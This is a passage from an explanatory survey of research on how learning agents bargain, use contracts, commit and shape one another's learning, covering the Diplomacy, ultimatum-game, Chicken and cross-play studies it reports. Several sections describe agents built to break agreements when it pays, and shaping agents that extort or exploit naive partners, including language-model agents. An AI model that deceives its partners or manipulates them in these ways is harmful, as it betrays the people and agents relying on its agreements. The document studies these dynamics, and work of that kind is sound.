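| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −1, −3 |

Under either contract, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. The fine is enough to secure cooperation, and by itself it gives each player 1 unit of the surplus. The signing payment does nothing for cooperation, but it moves B's unit to A. A ends up with 0, and B is left with −2, exactly what it would have got by refusing. (A could ask for 0.9 units instead, to give B a definite reason to sign.)

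The experiments do not show whether trained agents would divide the gains like this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that the researchers used for training, contracts could only fine defection and there was no signing payment, so two agents who signed and cooperated got −1 each, whichever of them had proposed the contract. The results in the other games don't answer the question either, because the researchers reported the agents' total reward and not each agent's share. The experiments support the prediction that contracts make agents more efficient, but only the theorem supports the prediction that the proposer takes everything.

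The 2022 paper states that its contracts can be unfair, and discusses remedies and games with several proposers. If a coin toss decided who proposes in the game above, each player's expected payoff would be −1, the average of 0 and −2. This is fair on average, but each contract is still as lopsided as before. Restricting the contracts to fines makes each outcome equal because the two players are in identical positions. If one player has more to gain from cooperation than the other, a rule that only deters defection leaves the gains unequal.

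A more recent paper, *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026), trains a principal, an agent that offers contracts to the others. The principal's objective includes fairness. It learned to offer everyone the same simple contract, with payment proportional to results, which evened out the agents' rewards without making the group less productive. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes the principal as a kind of central planner that may also take part in the game. The result is encouraging for people who can design the principal, but it doesn't show what a selfish proposer would offer.

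The proposer's role is also fixed in advance in Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026), *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which introduces a method of searching for contracts that are both feasible and good for the group. (Researchers have carried formal contracts over to language-model agents too, as in the Minecraft experiments of *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*.)

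How well contracting works depends on which contracts the designer makes available. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, prove that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward, even when agents cannot see everything. A richer set is also harder to explore, so they developed a training method to deal with this and tested it on single-move games and on simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same method on the Prisoner's Dilemma without a hand-picked set of contracts, the agents found no contract that both would accept and ended up defecting. Zhu and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Still, their result suggests that the gains the theorem attributes to the agents' self-interest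 depend partly on the designer's choice of contracts.

### Contracts in Diplomacy, kept and broken

In the studies described so far, the environment enforced the contracts or punished agents that broke them. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) also studied contracts that nobody enforces in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. They negotiate each turn and then reveal their moves at the same time. Units can support each other's moves. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a red unit and a blue unit of equal strength both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. With support from a second unit, the red one gets in. Players can also support each other's units, so they need one another and bargain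 over this support.

The researchers began with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They froze what these agents had learned and added a procedure for negotiating contracts between pairs of players, each lasting one turn. They tried two kinds of contract:

- A peace contract forbids each side to attack the other. It takes effect only if both propose it.
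- A joint plan specifies exactly what every unit on both sides will do. Each player can propose one plan to each other player, and then chooses a single plan from all those it has made or received. A plan takes effect if both parties choose it.

An agent evaluates a contract by simulating how the next turn might go with and without it, then looks for the contract that comes closest to the Nash bargaining solution. The agents are therefore designed to seek a fair division and do not have to discover it. Competition also discourages greedy proposals, because a player who receives a one-sided proposal can choose a better one from another player.

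When contracts were binding, agents that could agree on joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate, and those with peace contracts won up to 56% more often. All of these agents used the same underlying policy for choosing moves, so the advantage came from negotiation. The advantage grew with the number of players who could negotiate.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that broke their agreements. The simplest signed contracts and ignored them. More calculating agents assumed their partner would keep the agreement and chose their own best move on that basis. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

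The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal with a player again once it had broken a contract. This reduced the advantage of breaking contracts but did not always remove it. Other agents, called sanctioning agents, retaliated for the rest of the game by maximising their own chances of winning minus the offender's, rather than just their own chances. When sanctioning agents outnumbered contract-breakers, the contract-breakers won much less often than the sanctioning agents.

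The researchers also designed a more selective contract-breaker, which kept its agreements until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players were weak enough to make retaliation tolerable. They tuned both thresholds for play against six sanctioning agents. The best version kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than its opponents. When it did break an agreement, it did so late. In the peace-contract version, the breach came on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted an average of 101 turns. It went on to win just over half of those games.

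These numbers show that the threat of retaliation can keep an opportunistic agent almost completely honest. But the designers programmed the sanctioning agents to retaliate rather than letting them choose to, so the threats were credible from the start, even though carrying them out hurt the agents' own results. Programmed retaliation is a unilateral conditional commitment, which the researchers used to protect agreements that both sides had accepted. The same mechanism could also be used to coerce a neighbour by punishing it for refusing a lopsided contract, but Kramár and colleagues did not test that.

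Kramár and colleagues considered whether agents would keep imposing sanctions if given the choice. Sanctioning reduces an agent's own reward when many players break agreements, so the agent may have an incentive to leave it to others or to start breaking agreements itself. They found that a population of sanctioning agents is close to an equilibrium but not quite in one, and suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might stabilise it.

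### Proposing, committing and acting

In Diplomacy, the designers specified the negotiating procedure. Zhu and colleagues had agents learn the whole process in the three-stage game introduced in the first section, which they call a Markov commitment game. Each agent learns three separate policies: one for proposing its own action, one for deciding whether to commit to everyone's proposals, and one for acting when there is no joint commitment. The agents' rewards are unchanged, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage because transferring reward between agents may not be possible in practice.

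In differentiable commitment learning, a training method, an agent works out how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, and how their decisions would affect its own return. An ordinary reinforcement learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. In one version of the method, the agent has access to the others' policies, and in another it has to estimate those policies from the others' actions.

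This may still not be enough to find a good agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the players can commit jointly, but mutual defection remains one as well. Zhu and colleagues therefore added an optional penalty for proposals that would make somebody worse off. With it, agent *i* adjusts its proposals to increase

V*ᵢ* + λ Σ*ⱼ* min(0, Q*ⱼ*(plan) − Q*ⱼ*(no plan)).

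Here V*ᵢ* is the agent's own expected long-run return. Q*ⱼ*(plan) is agent *j*'s expected return if everyone carries out the proposed plan, and Q*ⱼ*(no plan) is its expected return if everyone acts freely. The sum covers all the agents, and λ scales the penalty. If a plan would lower one agent's expected return by 2 units and raise everyone else's, the penalty is 2λ. If it leaves nobody worse off, there is no penalty.

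With the penalty switched on, the agents are not purely selfish when they learn what to propose. The penalty steers them away from plans that somebody would probably veto anyway, but it does not favour equal shares. In the ten-unit problem, a 9–1 split would incur no penalty, because both players prefer it to nothing.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. They defected when they had no joint commitment. Independent learners ended in mutual defection. A mediator trained to maximise the players' total reward did second best, but a version of it with extra constraints never converged.

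The agents' commitment policies show that the fair outcome depended on each agent's power to veto a plan. The agents accepted plans for mutual cooperation and refused plans in which they would cooperate while the other defected. But they also accepted plans in which they would defect while the other cooperated, so they would have exploited a partner that allowed it. The game also leaves nothing to bargain over, because mutual cooperation is the only combination of actions that both players prefer to mutual defection. Any agreement that benefits both must therefore give them −1 each.

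A second task, played on a line of squares for 16 steps, has much the same structure. Each agent gains 1 unit of reward for every square it advances, and the other agent loses 2. The agents learned to stay back, while those trained by the other methods did not.

The third task better tests how agents divide a surplus. At each step, one player can take 2 units if the other yields, and the player who yields loses 1. If both try to take, or both yield, they get nothing. No single step can benefit both players, so Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once. The agents learned to take turns, earning an average of half a unit each per step.

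Taking turns is a fair convention, but other agreements would also leave both players better off than having none. If A took three times in every five steps and B took twice, A would gain 4 units and B would gain 1, so a selfish B should accept if it has no better offer. Agents can choose such a division only if a single commitment covers at least five steps, because in a shorter plan any uneven split of turns leaves one player with no gain or a loss. An equal division in this task is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for fairness if the agents could not have agreed on a less equal one.

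Finally, Zhu and colleagues tested agents in a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 and 10 players. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With the penalty for harmful proposals, agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time at every group size, and most contributed.

A plan can be very unequal even when almost everyone consents to it, because some players can free ride. Suppose seven of ten players contribute 1 unit each and the other three contribute nothing. The pool grows to 10.5 units and is split equally, so everybody receives 1.05. The seven contributors gain 0.05 units each, and the other three gain 1.05 each. All ten might accept this plan, since they are all better off than if nobody had contributed. Zhu and colleagues report average welfare and how often the agents agreed, but neither measures how evenly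 the agents contributed.

### When nobody can propose first

These experiments give good evidence that learning agents can use consensual contracts to escape outcomes that are bad for all parties. They give very little evidence about commitment races, because no agent in them can gain by proposing first. In *Get It in Writing*, the environment decides who proposes, and in Gifting, Diplomacy and the Markov commitment games, the agents propose at the same time.

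Suppose either player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could propose a contract at any time, and the other could accept only the first proposal. With signing payments, the first player to propose could expect close to 0, and the other close to −2. Each would then have a reason to propose quickly, even before working out which contract would be best, so requiring consent would not prevent a race to propose first. Agents that produce efficient contracts when the environment assigns them turns might behave quite differently under these rules.

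Requiring consent would limit the damage, however. If both players rushed to propose and each refused the other's terms, they would get −2 each, the same as without contracts. In the 7/3 game, by contrast, two players who both bind themselves lose everything. But the consent requirement protects only the parties to a contract. Two members of a larger group could still race to form an alliance at the expense of a third, as the agents in Gifting came close to doing.

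The proposer's advantage also depends on the other player's willingness to accept almost anything. In the contract with the signing payment, B gets −2 whether it signs or refuses, so it loses nothing by refusing. If B could bind itself in advance to refuse every contract except one that paid B 1 unit for signing, A would face the choice that B faced before, and B could take the whole surplus. A veto protects an agent, and the ability to commit to using it adds bargaining power. None of these experiments let an agent make that commitment.

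## Reinforcement learners that can refuse offers or shape the other's learning

Even without a formal commitment device, a learning agent can come close to committing itself to a veto. If it refuses every low offer for long enough, a partner that learns from experience will start to offer more. An agent can become this persistent because it learns a fixed habit or because its designers update it much less often than its partner.

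### How responders learn to refuse

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two reinforcement learners play the ultimatum game for more than a hundred million rounds. The proposer could offer 30%, 50% or 80% of the money, and the responder set the smallest share it would accept at one of the same three figures. The two swapped roles every round.

Both players used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Here the situation was what the two players had done in the previous round. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move, and then shifts that estimate part of the way towards

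reward just received + γ × highest estimate for the next situation.

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, so when it is high, recent experience soon outweighs what the agent learned earlier.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the players mostly settled on the even split. If there is 1 unit to divide in each round, accepting 30% forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 units to the responder, while refusing once and then receiving half forever is worth 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 units. The responder would come out ahead even if it had to refuse four times in a row before the proposer gave way, but not five. So a refusal that looks irrational in a single round can benefit the responder over many rounds, even if it has no preference for fairness.

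In the simulations, the players first learned to reach any deal. When both sides still choose almost at random, a responder earns about 0.53 units a round by accepting any offer, 0.43 by insisting on half and 0.27 by insisting on 80%, so responders soon stopped insisting on 80%. A proposer facing random responders earns most by offering half (0.33 units, against 0.23 for a low offer and 0.20 for a high one), which favors the even split early in learning.

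After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every offer succeeded and three patterns remained. In one, the proposer offered half to a responder that would have accepted less. This didn't last, because the proposer learned that it could offer 30%. The responder then sometimes tried insisting on half. If the proposer agreed, the even split became stable; otherwise, the responder went back to accepting 30%, and that split became stable.

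Once either habit had formed, random moves rarely changed it. A proposer whose low offers always succeed comes to value them at 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 units. By the formula above, a single refusal lowers that estimate only to about 6.75, still more than the 5 units that offering half is worth. Which habit forms therefore depends on early play, when the players' estimates are still easy to change.

The results were similar when Zheng and colleagues assigned the roles at random or kept them fixed. In a ring of 50 learners, each playing its two neighbours, the even split prevailed more than 80% of the time.

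### When fairness fails to emerge

Short-sighted responders have no reason to refuse a low offer. If the discount factor γ is 0.1, accepting 30% forever is worth 0.33 units, while refusing once to get half from then on is worth only 0.06. In the simulations with that discount factor and a low learning rate, only the low offer and its acceptance remained.

Patient players that forgot quickly were not reliably fair. With both α and γ at 0.9, they moved erratically between the even split, low offers, and even offers to responders that would have taken less. When players were both forgetful and short-sighted, responders accepted any offer and proposers chose almost at random.

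The even split was also less common when the low offer was larger. It was the outcome nearly every time when the low offer was 10% and about 80% of the time at 25%, while at 45% the two outcomes were roughly equally common. This fits the payoffs, since with γ = 0.9, refusing 45% once to get half afterwards is worth exactly as much as accepting 45% forever.

The experiment shows that self-interested learners can defend an even split, but an important limitation is that the designers gave the players only three options. A responder that wanted more than 30% had to ask for at least half, so the results don't establish whether the same learners would have stopped at 40% if they could.

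In a follow-up, *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave the learners a second objective, a bonus whenever both players received the same amount, and varied its weight. With no weight on the bonus, about 85% of choices were fair. With moderate weight, proposers offered half almost every time, but responders mostly stopped insisting on half and became willing to accept 30%. The researchers call these responders "forgiving".

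A responder loses nothing by being forgiving as long as the proposer cares about equality. But under these conditions it largely unlearns its willingness to refuse, which would protect it against a proposer that doesn't. When players cared only about the bonus, responders chose all three thresholds about equally often, because a failed deal leaves both players with nothing and so counts as equal.

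Patience and a long memory seem to help beyond this game. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that the two together also support cooperation between Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Refusals that don't pay

In the repeated ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer can make up the loss in later rounds. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) found refusals that are harder to justify. Chang trained two neural networks together, one to make offers and the other to accept or reject them. The networks had a deadline for dividing three goods, whose value shrank by 5% with each round of negotiation.

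At first the accepting network took whatever it was offered. Around epoch 1,600 of training, it began to let negotiations fail, and both networks' rewards fell sharply. The offering network then conceded a larger share. Chang calls the accepting network's behavior a non-credible threat, since a fully rational player would not carry it out.

A simpler game showed a similar pattern. The first player could offer either an even split or 10%, and the amount to divide grew by 30% each round. The networks learned to wait almost until the deadline. In the final round, the first player offered the even split 53% of the time, although a rational partner would have accepted 10%.

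A trained network's threat to refuse offers can work even if carrying it out is never worthwhile, because training changes the network's policy only gradually. The network follows that policy without reassessing each refusal, and meanwhile its partner learns from the failed deals. While the habit of refusing lasts, it has much the same effect as a commitment.

A less strategic possible explanation is that the accepting network held out too long by mistake during joint training. Chang found that networks playing against fixed opponents sometimes held out for better offers and missed the deadline. The offering network would have had the same reason to concede either way, but more training would probably remove the mistake, and the fairer offers might disappear with it.

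### Why training across a partner's learning creates a leader

Opponent shaping means training an agent to influence how its partner learns. In the most common design, the partner is a naive learner, which treats the shaping agent as a fixed part of its environment and updates its policy after every episode. The shaping agent plays through many of these updates, and its designers adjust it to increase its total reward across all the episodes. They then reset the partner and begin again.

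Suppose the two agents play the 7/3 game. The partner starts by committing half the time and changes that rate by 10 percentage points after each episode. The table gives the shaping agent's expected payoff per round if it always commits and if it always waits.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always commits | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7 | 5.25 |
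| Always waits | 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3 | 3.5 |

In the first episode, waiting earns more than committing, so an ordinary learner in the agent's place would move towards waiting. Its partner would then learn to commit, and the learner would end up with 3. But the shaping agent's training takes all six episodes into account. If the agent keeps committing, its partner learns to wait, and the later gains outweigh the early losses, so training reinforces the policy of committing.

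Shaping the other's learning gives the agent the advantage of a leader that commits before a follower responds. Nothing formally binds the agent, but it doesn't give way when its partner resists, because it learns on a slower timescale. It learns this policy by trial and error over many partners, so nobody has to teach it explicitly that commitment is valuable.

### From extortion to Chicken

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of an agent shaping another's learning. Its method, M-FOS, chooses a new policy for each episode based on the policies both players used in the last one. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its naive partner averaged −2.14, which is worse than the partner would have done by defecting every time.

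M-FOS began by copying its partner's last move, which taught the partner to cooperate. It then alternated between defecting outright and rewarding cooperation just enough to sustain it. Against a partner that computed its best response before every episode, M-FOS came close to a known extortion strategy, under which the partner still gains by cooperating but the extorter gains more.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler agent called Shaper, a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. Shaper exploited naive learners even more thoroughly, averaging −0.1 in a long Prisoner's Dilemma while they averaged −2.8. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, it earned 4.63 per episode and its partner earned −3.35. The coin result is less informative because an experienced agent could hold back a beginner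 just by reaching the coins first.

Language models can also shape a partner's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of two-billion-parameter language models that chose each move by producing a single token. They played in episodes of 20 rounds. The shaping model updated after every five episodes, while its partner updated after each one. The shaping model also received a running count of past outcomes, which gave it information about the effects of its partner's learning.

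In their version of Chicken, both players get 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If they crash, each loses 5. When both models were naive learners, each training run ended with one player always going straight and the other always swerving. Either player could be the one going straight, and both averaged 2.00 over ten runs. The shaping model got the higher payoff in every run. It sharply reduced its swerving early in training, and its partner learned to swerve. The final payoffs were 2.98 for the shaping model and 1.01 for its partner.

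This is effectively aggressive early commitment, and it still worked well when Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how often the partner swerved at the start, from about 75% of the time to about 25%. The shaping model earned between 2.95 and 3.00 in every case.

The researchers also tested whether the extra information alone explained the result. A naive learner that saw a count of outcomes within the current episode averaged 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, which looks like shaping. But when they changed the labels for the partner's moves so that the partner was more likely to go straight at first, that learner got 1.00 and its partner 3.00. Between two ordinary learners, the winner seems to be whichever starts out more aggressive. Training across the partner's updates removed that element of luck.

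The experiment used one small model and simple games with two moves. It also depended on retraining the partner on its own games, and many language models in use are not retrained this way.

### When both agents shape

Standing firm works only if the other side gives way. Lu and colleagues tested this in a much harsher version of Chicken. If both drivers swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If they crash, each scores −100. They compared M-FOS with LOLA, an older shaping method in which an agent predicts its partner's next learning step and tries to influence it.

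| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS with a learned opening | LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Two LOLA agents playing each other crashed about 86% of the time, judging from their average payoff. Each assumed that the other was a naive learner and would yield.

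The games between M-FOS and LOLA resemble a commitment race in which a difference of one update decided who got the larger share. From most random starting points, LOLA switches to going straight after a single update. M-FOS also had to start from a random policy, so LOLA was in effect committed before M-FOS could influence it, and M-FOS learned to give way. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening policy as well, M-FOS moved first and LOLA got the smaller share.

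Two M-FOS agents avoided disaster, but each had started training against only naive learners and gradually moved on to playing the other. This gave each agent a chance to learn that the other would not simply yield.

Without that experience, M-FOS behaves quite differently. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament that included versions of M-FOS and Shaper trained only against naive learners. In Chicken, both went straight, which had worked very well against naive learners. A new method called DUOS didn't yield to them, so their games against it mostly ended in crashes. M-FOS and Shaper also had the two lowest scores when playing copies of themselves, and both finished well behind ordinary naive learners.

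DUOS had the best self-play score in Chicken of any tournament entrant, but its training partly explains this. In 40% of its training games, DUOS played itself, and Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of the two payoffs. Neither copy could gain at the other's expense in those games, so this result is weak evidence that selfish shaping agents will find a fair convention on their own.

Khan and colleagues also paired shaping agents with one another in a grid-world version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. All had trained against naive learners, and none updated its parameters during the test. Two Shapers each earned 16.48 per episode, and two M-FOS agents each earned 16.25. When a Shaper played an M-FOS agent, the Shaper earned 7.32 and the M-FOS agent earned 5.08. Two naive learners trained together earned 5.56 each, so the mixed pair missed most of the gain from cooperating.

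In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two extorters can do well if they keep learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) first trained an agent against many different fixed opponents, so that it learned to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

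The middle step matters for language models because they can also adapt within a conversation. The frozen agent's parameters never changed, but a partner could still exploit how it adapted during play, so an agent may be open to shaping even if nobody retrains it.

The payoffs may explain why two extorters learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while two agents that always go straight in Chicken crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains nothing by always defecting, because its partner's best reply is to defect too. To extort, it has to reward the partner for cooperating at least some of the time. When two extorters meet, each therefore responds to the other's cooperation with some of its own, and training can build on that. In Chicken, an agent that always goes straight already gives its partner a reason to swerve, so it never needs to learn to reward anyone, and two such agents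 have no reciprocal cooperation for training to build on.

The DUOS results support the first half of this explanation. By the end of their games, naive learners were cooperating with DUOS 92.9% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the figure was 14.1%. In that game, DUOS had to keep changing its policy in response to its partner rather than simply persist with one.

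### Why persistence is fair in one game and unfair in another

The responder that keeps refusing 30% and the driver that keeps going straight both make the other side lose payoff by resisting, until it adapts. One reason the outcomes differ is that the two Q-learners adapt at the same speed. The proposer can also hold out, and in some runs it wins. But each time the responder refuses a 30% offer, the proposer loses 0.7 units and the responder loses only 0.3, so a long dispute hurts the proposer more. At an even split, both lose the same amount from a refusal.

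A shaping agent can win concessions even when it has more to lose from deadlock than its partner. In the 7/3 game, the committed player loses 7 units in a deadlock and its partner loses only 3. But the committed player doesn't adjust to its losses until the partner has finished learning, and by then the partner has usually given way.

What a player can get by being stubborn also depends on the available moves. If a responder insists on half, the proposer can get no more than the other half. In Chicken, a player can only be stubborn by going straight, which claims the larger share. It cannot insist on an equal outcome with a single move, and would need a policy that depends on what the other player did before, such as taking turns or punishing a player who went straight in the last round.

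Refusal can therefore lead to uneven splits as well as fair ones. Suppose the responder in the ultimatum game were a shaping agent that always insisted on 80%. A proposer that learned in the ordinary way would eventually offer 80%, because keeping 20% is better than keeping nothing. If the proposer were the shaping agent, it could keep offering 30% until the responder stopped refusing. None of these studies tried either arrangement, although both would need only small changes to existing experiments. An even split between two learners that adapt at the same speed is poor evidence of how either would divide the money with a slower learner.

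## Agents trained separately and then made to bargain

Agents that train together can adapt to each other before testing. Cross-play removes that advantage by pairing agents from separate training runs, so it is the best design for finding deadlock.

### What training together hides

In the lever game from the first section, agents that trained together settled on a convention that separately trained agents didn't share. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) points out that once two agents have found one equilibrium, neither has a reason to explore other equilibria on its own.

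Hu and colleagues measured how much such conventions can matter in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. One type of agent averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with its training partner, but only 2.52 with separately trained agents of the same type. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

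One remedy is to scramble the labels of interchangeable features, such as the card colours, separately for each agent during training, so that the agents cannot build conventions on them. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. It would not help much in bargaining, where the players can usually tell the options apart but want different ones.

Most cross-play studies run the same program several times with different random seeds and treat the resulting agents as if they came from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this shortcut in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using 11 versions of one program that differed in technical details. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, and agents from different runs of the same version scored 4.89. The shortcut seems reasonable, at least in the one purely cooperative game they tested.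 But all 11 versions pursued the same goal, whereas companies whose agents bargain with each other may also disagree about what is fair.

### Three defensible answers to one game

In the first section's example from Stastny and colleagues, two players get nothing unless they both pick the same one of two options. A welfare function combines the players' payoffs into a single measure of how good an outcome is. The table applies three common welfare functions to each option and to a coin toss between them.

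| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second option | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian function adds the payoffs and ranks the first option highest. The egalitarian function takes the lower payoff and ranks the second option highest. The Nash function multiplies the payoffs and ranks the coin toss highest. If the first option has probability p, the product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), which is largest at p = ½. All three are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change the result.

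Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" for cases where designers have trained their agents on conflicting welfare functions. It doesn't arise when the players are in identical positions, as in the ten-unit problem, and it doesn't always arise when their positions differ. If the two options gave A and B (15, 10) and (1, 11), B would prefer the second, but no impartial welfare function would rank it higher, because it has a lower total, leaves the worse-off player with less and is more unequal. Agreeing to be impartial can therefore rule out some selfish demands, but in the game above A and B still have respectable reasons to want different outcomes.

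### Testing separately trained learners

To see whether this matters in practice, Stastny and colleagues trained agents on two kinds of game. The first was social dilemmas, which have one obvious way to cooperate. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

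The second kind was bargaining problems. One was the (4, 1) or (2, 2) game, played repeatedly. The other was a new version of the Coin Game with two types of coin. To collect a cooperation coin, both players must step on it at the same time, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. The total reward is highest if the players always go for cooperation coins. A designer who also cares about equality would want the disadvantaged player to take a disagreement coin now and then without being punished for it.

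The researchers used two learning methods, LOLA and amTFT. LOLA, the opponent-shaping method from the previous section, has no explicit standard of fairness. In amTFT, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that hurts its partner as much as possible, and it switches to the second when it detects a defection. Some amTFT agents maximised total reward, while others maximised total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

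Comparing results across games requires a measure of success that does not take sides between the welfare functions. For each welfare function w in use, Stastny and colleagues calculated

[w(outcome) − w(failure)] / [highest possible w − w(failure)]

and took the largest value as the pair's normalized score. With the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, always choosing the first option scores 1, and so does always choosing the second. A pair that matches on the first option half the time and otherwise fails scores 0.5.

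In the social dilemmas, separately trained agents generally cooperated about as well as agents that had trained together. In the bargaining problems, they scored slightly lower than agents trained together when both followed the same welfare function, and much lower when they followed different ones. LOLA agents had no built-in welfare function, but in the (4, 1) or (2, 2) game they still settled on different options in different training runs, and agents from those runs failed to match when paired.

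In the new Coin Game, the conflict depends on which player holds which principle. With amTFT, two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 in cross-play and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 in one arrangement of seats and 0.92 in the other, probably because each agent's principle favours itself in the low-scoring arrangement. There, the disadvantaged player is inequality-averse and takes a disagreement coin to even things out, which its utilitarian partner treats as a defection and punishes. With the seats reversed, the advantaged player would tolerate such a move, but its utilitarian partner never makes it. Agents with different principles can therefore cooperate quite well if each agent's principle favours the other, at least in a game that doesn't require them to match exactly.

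The LOLA results for this game are weaker evidence. Nearly all the trained agents ended up close to the egalitarian outcome, and the researchers classified some as utilitarian because of small differences. Pairs of agents with different classifications showed little additional failure. In the (4, 1) or (2, 2) game, the researchers discarded any amTFT agent trained as a utilitarian that learned the egalitarian outcome. This makes the comparison between norms cleaner, but it makes the results less useful for estimating how often separately trained agents would disagree in practice.

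### Agents that can follow several norms

An agent that mistakes a different idea of fairness for cheating will punish a partner that is trying to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which can follow any of several welfare functions on a list. If such an agent finds that its partner is following a different function from the list, it picks a function again at random. It punishes only behaviour that no function on the list can explain.

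In the worst arrangement of the new Coin Game, replacing one of the two rigid agents with a norm-adaptive one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one was replaced. Two norm-adaptive agents scored 0.91. In the (4, 1) or (2, 2) game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no welfare function in common.

This flexibility can leave a player with less when the other player's agent is inflexible. Suppose A's agent will follow either norm and B's agent insists on the egalitarian one. A's agent keeps picking until it chooses the egalitarian norm, after which A gets 2 units per round. If both agents were flexible and equally likely to end up on either option, A would average 3 units per round.

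An agent can be flexible and still favour its own side. Suppose that in each round both agents pick one of two options at random until they match, and then stay with that option. If each agent picks each option half the time, they fail once on average before matching. If A's agent instead picks A's favourite 90% of the time, they match just as quickly, but they settle on A's favourite 90% of the time. So B has a reason to bias its agent too. If both agents pick their own side's favourite 90% of the time, they have only an 18% chance of matching in each round, and they fail about four and a half times on average before they do.

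Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can remove this trade-off completely. Suppose both norms are stable, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating alone from either one. If A's agent plays its utilitarian policy against B's egalitarian one, A cannot get more than 2 units per round, because otherwise A would gain by deviating from the egalitarian norm. By the same reasoning, B cannot get more than 1. Both agents would do at least as well under either norm, and one would do strictly better. To get more than this against an unfamiliar norm, an agent has to give up some of the firmness that made its own norm stable, and a partner can exploit that.

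One proposal is to train agents to discuss which principle to use. This might well help, but agents can also disagree about how to choose the principle.

### Why a developer might prefer a rigid agent

Because of this trade-off, developers face a bargaining problem too. Suppose two developers are about to release agents for the (4, 1) or (2, 2) game. Each can release either a rigid agent that always insists on its developer's favourite option or a flexible one. The table gives A's payoff first and leaves out the few rounds that flexible agents need to find a match.

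| | B's agent is rigid | B's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent is rigid | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A's agent is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

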